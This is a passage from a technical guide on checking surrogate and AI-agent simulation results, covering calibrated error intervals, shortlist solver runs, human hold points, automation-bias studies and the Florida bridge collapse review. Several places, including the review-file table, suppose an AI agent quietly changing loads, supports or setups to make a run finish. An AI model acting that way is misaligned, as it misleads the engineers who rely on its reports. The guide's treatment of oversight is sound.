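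An accurate pressure field doesn't guarantee an accurate drag figure either. Drag is a sum over the whole surface, so small errors can cancel or add up. In one test by Nerrise and colleagues, a retrained surrogate predicted pressure and friction better than one trained from scratch, but its drag error was nearly three times as large. For the bracket, a surrogate could miss the only value that matters, the peak stress at the fillet, while predicting the stress accurately over 99% of the surface.

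The test should therefore imitate the decision. If engineers will use the surrogate to pick five designs out of 70, they can test it by having it pick five from 70 held-out designs that the solver has already evaluated. The difference in solver results between the best of those five and the best of all 70 is the performance lost by relying on the surrogate. Jakeman and colleagues recommend a similar test for optimisation, which compares the surrogate's best design with a trusted optimum.

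Ranking similar designs is hard for surrogates. *HGPTrans* (2026), which predicts the drag of real cars, cautions that surrogates tend to capture differences between vehicle families more reliably than small variations within a family. It recommends using surrogates for early screening and conventional simulation for the final check. A surrogate's errors can change from one variation to the next, unlike a solver's shared errors, so the usual argument that errors cancel in a comparison is weaker for surrogates.

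Conservation checks can find some bad predictions without a solver run. If the surrogate predicts the air flow around a car, the mass entering an imaginary box around the car must equal the mass leaving it. There is less to check when a surrogate returns only one number, but symmetry can help. The NACA 0012 has the same shape above and below, so its lift must be zero at 0° and its drag must be the same at 5° and −5°. A prediction that fails such a test by more than the permitted error is wrong, but passing is only weak evidence that a prediction is right.

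### Prediction intervals from past errors

Conformal calibration turns a surrogate's past errors into an interval around each new prediction. It works with any surrogate and doesn't assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. The engineer takes n designs that played no part in training, runs the solver on each and sorts the absolute errors from smallest to largest. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the half-width of the interval is the k-th smallest error, where

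k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration errors and a 90% target, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that the 90th smallest error in drag coefficient is 0.006. If the surrogate predicts 0.300 for a new car, the interval runs from 0.294 to 0.306.

If the new car comes from the same population as the 99 calibration cars, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 errors are sorted. In 90 of those places, it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. This argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 100 cars would not change the probabilities.

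The 90% coverage is an average over many possible calibration sets. With 99 errors, the true coverage of a particular interval typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. A 99% target would use the largest of the 99 errors, and a stricter target would need more solver runs.

The surrogate's interval covers the solver's result, not the real drag. In the wind-tunnel example, the solver understated the drag by 0.007 to 0.017. If the same error applies to the new car, its real drag could be from 0.301 to 0.323. The car may well exceed a limit of 0.310, even though the surrogate's interval alone makes that limit look safe.

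*Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (Jia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows why calibration is worthwhile. A surrogate was trained to predict its own 90% intervals for drag, but these contained the solver's value for only 84% of the 50 test cars. Calibration raised this to 94%, which is consistent with 90% for so few cars. The calibrated intervals averaged about ±4% of the drag, which is too wide to separate two designs that differ by 1%.

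Their results for surface pressure also show that overall coverage can mislead. The narrowest intervals covered 90% of the points across all 50 cars, but less than 90% on 15 of those cars. Prediction errors on the same car tend to occur together, so thousands of points don't provide thousands of independent tests.

The same applies to families. Each family counts as one observation, so the formula needs at least nine held-out families to guarantee 90% coverage for a family the surrogate has never seen. With GM's five, it can guarantee at most 83% (five in six).

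### When an optimiser chooses the design

An optimiser breaks the guarantee in two ways. It selects designs partly because the surrogate overestimates their performance, an effect known as the optimiser's curse, and it moves into regions that the calibration designs don't cover.

Selecting the design with the lowest predicted drag is enough to make the surrogate's 90% error interval less reliable for that design. Suppose the solver would give 1,000 cars the same drag coefficient, 0.300, and the surrogate's errors are symmetrical, with 90% of them within 0.006. About 50 predictions are then more than 0.006 too low. The optimiser picks the lowest prediction, so the ±0.006 interval around it misses 0.300, although 90% of the 1,000 intervals contain it. Real candidates differ in quality, which makes the effect smaller, but the interval for the selected design is still less reliable than the stated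 90%.

The GM results suggest that error intervals calibrated on familiar designs can fail on unfamiliar ones. If the errors on the four known families average 8 N and are roughly normal, a 90% interval is about ±17 N. On the unseen SUV family, the average error was 76 N, so most of those intervals would miss. This failure would not show up in the calibration data, because they include only errors from familiar families.

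Several measures restore some protection:

- **Keep the optimiser inside the permitted range.** The range has to limit combinations of dimensions as well as each one.
- **Calibrate on the optimiser's own proposals.** Engineers can draw some of them at random and run the solver on each. Nine runs are enough for a 90% interval, which then uses the largest of the nine errors, although its true coverage typically varies by about nine percentage points. The interval applies to other proposals from the same round, and engineers have to recalibrate when the optimiser moves on.
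- **Give more weight to calibration designs that resemble the new ones.** This can correct for a moderate shift if the company can estimate how much more often the optimiser proposes each kind of design. It can't help where there are no calibration designs at all.
- **Run the solver on the winner.** Random sampling protects an average proposal, but the best-looking one is still a selected design, so it needs its own run.

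The company can also add the new solver results to the training data for the next round. It then needs fresh designs for calibration, because the surrogate's errors are smaller on designs it has trained on than on new ones.

### What a final solver run leaves

Surrogates are well suited to comparing many designs. If one solver run takes ten hours, simulating 5,000 designs would take one machine nearly six years. A surrogate trained on 400 runs needs 4,000 hours of simulation first, but can then score all 5,000 designs in minutes or hours, so engineers can consider shapes they would never have had time to simulate. If they then run the solver on the best 20, a wrong prediction about any of those wastes one run but doesn't affect the product.

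The solver can also start from the surrogate's prediction and correct it until the flow equations balance. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026) tests this on 1,085 flow cases with new wing shapes. If the solver converges and passes its checks, the engineer has an ordinary solver result. For cases that failed the checks, the study's accuracy comparison used the surrogate's original prediction. A company using this method should label such cases as unsolved.

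The savings depend on how often the company reuses the surrogate. Jakeman and colleagues object to leaving out the computation needed to generate the training data. They also cite a review in which 79% of 76 papers claiming to beat standard flow solvers had compared their methods with weak baselines. Keum and Warey write that covering every vehicle family and generation could take more simulations than developing the vehicles does.

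Some risk remains after the final run because the surrogate may reject a good design, which then never reaches the solver. Suppose that one of 1,000 designs is 3% better than the rest, which are all equal, and that the surrogate's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2%. If only the top 20 go to the solver, the best design has about a 70% chance of being left out. Sending the top 100 reduces this to about 40%. A company that cares about gains of a few per cent should therefore run the solver on a longer shortlist.

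Running the solver on a random sample of rejected designs can reveal that the surrogate is biased against a whole type, such as cars with open wheels, but it will rarely find one excellent design among hundreds.

The final run also repeats any error in the setup that produced the training data, such as modeling a flange as rigid, and it can't reveal problems in quantities the setup omits, such as the extra crimping force on the redesigned stent.

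A company can skip the final solver run only if the surrogate's error is no larger than the margin that remains after allowing for the solver's error. For the ten tested brackets, the validated procedure gave an error of about ±7 MPa on a stress of 60 MPa, and the allowable stress is 70 MPa. That leaves 3 MPa for the surrogate's error, on a design that an engineer chose within the permitted range without using the surrogate to search for it. The solver takes only minutes for a bracket, so skipping the run would save almost no time. Skipping a crash simulation that takes many hours would save more, but a wrong prediction would also do more harm.

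## Arrange human review and sign-off

A person has to decide whether a result from a solver or a surrogate is good enough to build on. This review is another check against silent errors, and like the others it misses some. How many it misses depends on when the reviewer sees the work, what the file contains, and whether the reviewer has the time, skill and authority to reject it.

### Four hold points

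A hold point is a stage where work stops until a named person approves the work so far. An agent can go from request to finished report in minutes, so without hold points a person sees only the finished report. Four hold points cover most analyses.

| Hold point | Who decides | Question to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | The engineer responsible for the simulation, with the designer | Does the request describe the real part, and what does it leave out? |
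| Before an expensive or first-of-kind run | The engineer responsible for the simulation | Does the setup match the request, and does the template suit this part? |
| Before a result enters the design | A reviewer who did not work on the analysis | Is the number right, and accurate enough for this decision? |
| Release | The person responsible for the product | Does all the evidence, including tests, justify the remaining risk? |

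The first hold point is the easiest to skip, but it is also where stopping an error in the request takes the least effort. A colleague could have cleared up the factory study's ambiguous request about doubled demand in a minute. For the bracket, someone who knows the machine would ask how stiff the bolted joint is. In *Catching Your AI's Hallucination* (Wong, 2026), Santosh Kini, who manages simulation products at the software company Keysight, similarly warns that an AI tool fills the gaps in an underdefined problem with assumptions.

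The last two hold points need sign-off from different people. prostep ivip's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), a white paper by the car-parts makers Bosch and ZF and the consultancy UNITY, separates responsibility for the simulation from responsibility for the product. For the bracket, the simulation engineer is responsible for the stress figure and its error, and the product manager is responsible for the decision to sell a bracket with that much margin.

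Every reviewer needs the power to stop work. Reviewers should be able to reject a number because evidence is missing, without having to prove it wrong. They shouldn't report to the manager whose deadline depends on their approval. Where the law requires an engineer's seal, the engineer who will seal the work has to take part from the first hold point.

The number of hold points should follow the risk of the decision.

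| Risk | Hold points that need a person | Who reviews the result |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as ranking three fillets | Problem statement | The designer, with a colleague checking a random sample |
| Medium | The first three | A colleague who did not work on the analysis |
| High, such as skipping the fatigue test | All four | An independent engineer who also has a separate model or measurements |

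### The review file

The reviewer needs enough material to follow the analysis without asking the agent about it.

| Item | On the bracket | What the reviewer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Original request and context of use | Release without a fatigue test, at 3 g and 25 Hz | Reads it before anything else |
| Every assumption, and who or what made it | 2 kg box: the drawing. Rigid flange: the agent | Traces each value that the agent chose |
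| Differences from the approved template | A new fillet radius and a changed support | Looks for changes that nobody requested |
| Results of the automatic checks | Mass, reaction force, natural frequency | Confirms that every check ran on this version of the file |
| Logs of all attempts | Three failed runs before the one that finished | Finds out what the agent changed to make it finish |
| Mesh and validation evidence | Three meshes at the fillet, a measured frequency | Compares the total error with the 10 MPa margin |
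| Files to rerun the case | Input file, solver version, extraction script | Reruns the case, at least for high-risk decisions |

A program should assemble this file from saved data. It can list the differences from the template by comparing two input files and copy the logs directly from the software that runs the agent. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) proposes the same principle for AI-written software, tying approval to evidence from outside the model instead of the model's assessment of itself.

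The agent's summary is no substitute, because it comes from the model that made the setup. If the agent never identified the rigid flange as a choice, the summary won't list it as an assumption. Fluent explanations also give less protection than one might expect. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes a randomised study in which a biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding explanations reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but chance could explain that improvement. The summary therefore belongs at the back of the file, for the reviewer to read last.

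Results also need their caveats attached. NASA's handbook provides a form that lists violated assumptions, exceeded limits, problems during setup, waived requirements and known defects. The analyst describes each one that applies and gives a reason for proceeding anyway. The handbook also suggests putting placards on the results. A label reading "rigid flange assumed" across the bracket's stress plot would stay with the plot when someone pastes it into a presentation.

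### How reviewers fail

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Stein distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. For a reviewer, accepting a wrong stress figure is an error of commission, and overlooking a missing load because every check passed is an error of omission.

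The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

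Training in the use of AI doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received LLM advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

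Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. They overturned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 cases, about 7%, and time pressure made these errors larger but no more frequent. They corrected a wrong judgement after good advice in 29 cases. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%.

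The choice of participants seems to explain some of the variation in findings on automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used paid crowd workers or tasks that participants did not do in their jobs. The evidence for bias was much weaker where experts did realistic tasks from their own work. Such studies are rare. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that 20 of 22 experiments on reliance used lay people or crowd workers.

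Direct evidence from engineering is thinner still. Stein, who writes about nuclear safety reviews, acknowledges this and argues from medicine and aviation. Reviewers who have months to work don't face the pressure of a cockpit, but they have time to get used to a system that is usually right and to lose practice at checking it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites the nearest controlled evidence, an experiment in which expert developers worked with AI-written code reviews. They found more minor problems than developers without such reviews, but did not find a greater number of serious ones or save any time. On the bracket, AI remarks about plot labels and file names could similarly occupy the reviewer while nobody questions the joint.

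The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. Rejecting a simulation can require a new run, delay the design and lead to an argument with the project manager. A company should therefore make "return to analyst" as quick to select as "approve".

Adding signatures helps less than it seems to. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but requiring people to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. Two reviewers should therefore each be accountable for a separate part, for example one for the loads and the other for the joint.

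### The peer review of the Florida bridge

On 15 March 2018, the main span of a pedestrian bridge at Florida International University fell onto a busy road in Miami, killing six people. A crew had set the span on its piers five days earlier. AI played no part, but the design had passed an independent peer review. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) documents how that review failed.

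The span broke where a diagonal of its concrete truss met the deck. FIGG, the design firm, had designed this joint using models that gave a sliding force of less than 1,000 kips (4.4 MN). After the collapse, four Federal Highway Administration staff members each modelled the bridge in a different program, and their results were between 1,806 and 1,846 kips. One of FIGG's own models had given about 2,000 kips, but FIGG did not use that result, and NTSB could not determine why. FIGG also overestimated the joint's strength by multiplying a clamping force that helped resist sliding by 1.25 instead of 0.90.

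State rules required a review by an outside firm, but FIGG had planned to use another of its own offices and had no budget for an outside one. Louis Berger bid $110,000, then agreed to do the same work for $61,000, in seven weeks instead of ten. Its engineer built a separate model in a different program, as the rules required, but the model covered only the finished bridge, and the engineer did not analyse the joints or the stages of construction. The engineer told investigators that the budget and schedule had not allowed for analysing the joints. Louis Berger still certified that the plans met all requirements.

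Florida's transport department missed chances to notice the problem. It let FIGG submit the 90% complete plans for the superstructure without the review documents. In 2013 it had turned down Louis Berger's application to work on complex concrete bridges, but its website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified, and nobody checked the original records.

When large cracks appeared at the joint, FIGG had a crew retighten the steel rods in the diagonal, which was not in the design plans. No independent engineer reviewed this change, and the span fell during the work. The NTSB lists both the inadequate peer review and the lack of independent review of the retightening among the contributing causes of the collapse.

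Each of these failures could recur when an agent does the analysis. A reviewer could build a second model of the bracket in another solver, compare the stress in the middle of the plate and never look at the joint. The review plan should therefore name the places and load cases to check, and the approval should state what the reviewer did not examine. If the budget shrinks, the company has to reduce what the approval covers or postpone the decision. Any later design change, however urgent, goes back to the reviewer. *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, a commentary by a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers, also stresses defining complex roles and responsibilities.

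Florida's rules contain a useful definition of first-of-kind work. They call for independent review of new bridge types, materials and construction methods, unusual connections, and anything the standard specifications don't cover. A company could write a similar list for its agents, covering new types of part, material, joint and load, and any new version of the language model or solver.

### Comparing the remedies

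The easiest remedy is for reviewers to estimate the answer before they see it, which Stein recommends for conclusions that matter to safety. The bracket's reviewer might write "60 MPa with a rigid flange, 80 or more if the joint flexes" before opening the result. The experiments give this some indirect support. The pathologists and cadets had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and they seldom gave up a correct one, whereas the radiologists rated each image with the suggestion in view. These studies differ in many other ways and count errors differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. An estimate can't expose an assumption that the reviewer shares with the agent.

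Building an independent model costs more but can reveal more errors. The four government models of the Florida bridge agreed to within about 2% at the joint that failed, which made it very hard to attribute the higher force to one person's modelling. Such agreement is persuasive only if the models could have disagreed. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time, but more than 10% of the time when several AIs agreed on the wrong answer. If two agents both assume a rigid flange, their agreement could likewise make a reviewer more confident without testing that assumption. The second modeller should therefore start from the request and the real part, without seeing the first setup.

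Seeded errors are the only remedy here that also measures how well review works. Someone plants a known error in a copy of a finished analysis and sends it for review without warning the reviewer. The errors should be ones that the automatic checks miss, since reviewers will rarely see the others. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of this kind must count correct work left alone as well as errors caught, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A small number of seeded errors gives only a rough estimate of one reviewer's detection rate. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 could have a true rate between 48% and 85%. The company also needs a register of the planted cases, and software that withdraws them before anyone can use them in a design.

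Limiting reviewers' workload protects the other remedies. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 software developers, in which the time spent reviewing each change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Simulation agents could create a similar backlog. If reviewers can do six full reviews a day and the agents produce ten results a day that need one, the company should pause the agents when the queue is full rather than shorten the reviews. It can set the limit by checking whether reviewers catch fewer of its seeded errors late in the day.

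Reviewers also have to be able to do the analysis themselves. Krystian Link of the software reseller Rand told Wong that people who learned on simulation tools without AI know what to expect, which makes AI errors easier to catch. New engineers may never get that practice. Prevatt (2026) raises the same concern about professional judgement in structural engineering in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*. Stein recommends regular exercises without AI, which require the company to keep the older tools and procedures available.

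Reviewers should have experience in the specific kind of work they review, so a fluid-flow specialist with twenty years' experience might not qualify to review the bracket. Florida required a reviewing firm to employ at least three licensed engineers, each with five years' experience of designing complex concrete bridges. For the bracket, the reviewer could sensibly be required to have analysed vibrating parts by hand, seen such results compared with tests, and recently passed a test on finding seeded errors.

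### How many errors get through

Suppose that 14% of setups contain silent errors, that automatic checks miss 12.5% of those, and that a reviewer misses 30% of the rest. The share that escapes is

0.14 × 0.125 × 0.30 ≈ 0.5%.

If a company ran 2,000 analyses a year, 280 would initially be set up wrongly. The checks would let 35 of them through, and the reviewer would miss about 11 of those 35.

These rates come from different tasks and don't describe any real company. The 14% is roughly Claude Opus 5.5's failure rate in the factory study, and the 12.5% is the share of planted failures that the visual review in AI CFD Scientist missed. The 30% is an assumption, and the very experienced radiologists did worse.

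Multiplying the rates also assumes that the reviewer finds the errors the checks miss as easily as any others. That is unlikely, because an error can be hard for both to find. Suppose one error in ten concerns something the request leaves out, such as the joint's stiffness, and that the checks miss all of these errors while the reviewer misses 90%. Suppose also that both do better on the other errors, so their average miss rates over all errors are still 12.5% and 30%. The reviewer then misses 77% of the errors that get past the checks.

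| Assumption | Errors that escape, of 2,000 analyses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The checks and the reviewer miss errors independently | 11 | 0.5% |
| One error in ten is hard for both | 27 | 1.3% |
| The reviewer misses every error that the checks miss | 35 | 1.8% |
| Independent misses, but the checks miss half of all errors | 42 | 2.1% |

The last row uses a more realistic rate for the checks, close to that of the behavioural checks in the factory study. A company that wants to use this calculation should measure how many seeded errors the reviewer catches, using only errors that have already passed the company's checks.

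The same figures help compare ways of choosing what to review. Assume that the company corrects the errors its checks find, that a review takes 40 minutes, and that the reviewer misses 30% of the remaining 35 errors. For review by exception, assume that the company's rules select 300 results containing 60% of the errors.

| Method | Reviews a year | Hours | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 2,000 | 1,333 | 11 |
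| A random 10% | 200 | 133 | 33 |
| Exceptions | 300 | 200 | 20 |

Reviewing every run takes most of one engineer's working year. Only one result in 57 is wrong, and the reviewer misses some errors, so they would find one about once in 80 reviews and could easily become less careful. Reviewing a random sample catches few errors, but it helps estimate how many remain. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong in 200 randomly chosen results, the true error rate is below about 2.1% with 95% confidence, allowing for missed errors.

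Review by exception uses time best if the rules pick out the right cases. Good triggers include a value that the agent chose without a source, a result close to its limit, many repair attempts, and a design outside the tested range. An agent's statement that it is unsure can also trigger review, but this misses errors that the agent reports with confidence. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with hospital clinicians, found that withholding some of the AI's predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased the number of real cases that went undetected.

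The reviewer should receive these exceptions without the agent's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

The three methods work best together. Reviewers examine every high-risk decision in full, only the exceptions among the rest, and a small random sample to find what the exception rules miss.

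### The case for less human review

People don't always improve on an AI's work. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. If the same holds for simulation, a reviewer could sometimes replace a correct result with a wrong one. In the welding workshop, AI-built models led to the discovery of an error that an expert team had published.

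*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) studies policies under which AI decides some cases alone and assists people with others. In its fact-checking experiment, people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they put in less effort when a prediction was confident. A human check may therefore add delay but little benefit in cases where the AI is very reliable.

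This is a good argument for dropping routine review of low-risk results. If an agent ranks three fillets before a full analysis and a shaker test, an hour spent on the ranking is probably worth less than an hour spent on the joint. The argument is weaker for decisions that no later test will check. The medical trial compared average scores on written cases that contained the necessary facts, while the bracket's main risk comes from a fact the request leaves out. In the welding workshop, the new models revealed a disagreement but did not locate the mistake.

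AI reviewers cannot yet safely replace human ones. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to the web framework Django, of which 55 were wrong although they had passed the project's usual tests. The strongest model accepted 45% of the wrong changes even at its best setting. The models rejected correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the written request may not have asked for the behaviour that stricter tests checked, so the results may overstate the models' failure rate. An AI reviewing a bracket would face the same difficulty, because it too would compare the work with an incomplete request.

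It is also uncertain how much a human reviewer adds in such cases. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts student work with deliberately wrong scores, labelled as coming from a person or AI. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), a member of the team says that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". An engineering company can test its reviewers by planting errors in the work they review, and could then reduce review where they find nothing that the checks miss.

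### A review plan for the bracket

The decision is to release the aluminium bracket without a fatigue test, for a machine that shakes it at 3 g and 25 Hz. The risk is high because the box could fall on an operator. The stress limit at the fillet is 70 MPa, including all known errors.

| Hold point | Who decides | What that person does | Work stops if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Simulation engineer, with the designer | Visits the machine, writes down the loads and names a source for the joint's stiffness | The joint's stiffness has no source |
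| First run | Simulation engineer | Compares the setup with the request and the approved template | The agent changed a load, support, material, dimension or limit |
| Entry into the design | Independent reviewer from another team | Estimates the stress before opening the result, traces every value that the agent chose, reads the logs of all attempts and checks the joint with a separate model | The stress plus its error exceeds 70 MPa, or nobody can explain a gap between the estimate and the result |
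| Release | Product manager | Reads the reviewer's statement and the measurements on real brackets, then signs for this bracket, joint and machine speed | The measured natural frequency is below 42 Hz, strain measurements are missing, or the design has changed since the review |

The reviewer has half a day to review this case and may reject it solely because evidence is missing. The approval lists anything the reviewer did not examine. If the plate thickness, bolt, box or machine speed changes, the bracket goes back to the first hold point. If the agent or solver version changes, any new analysis goes back to the second.
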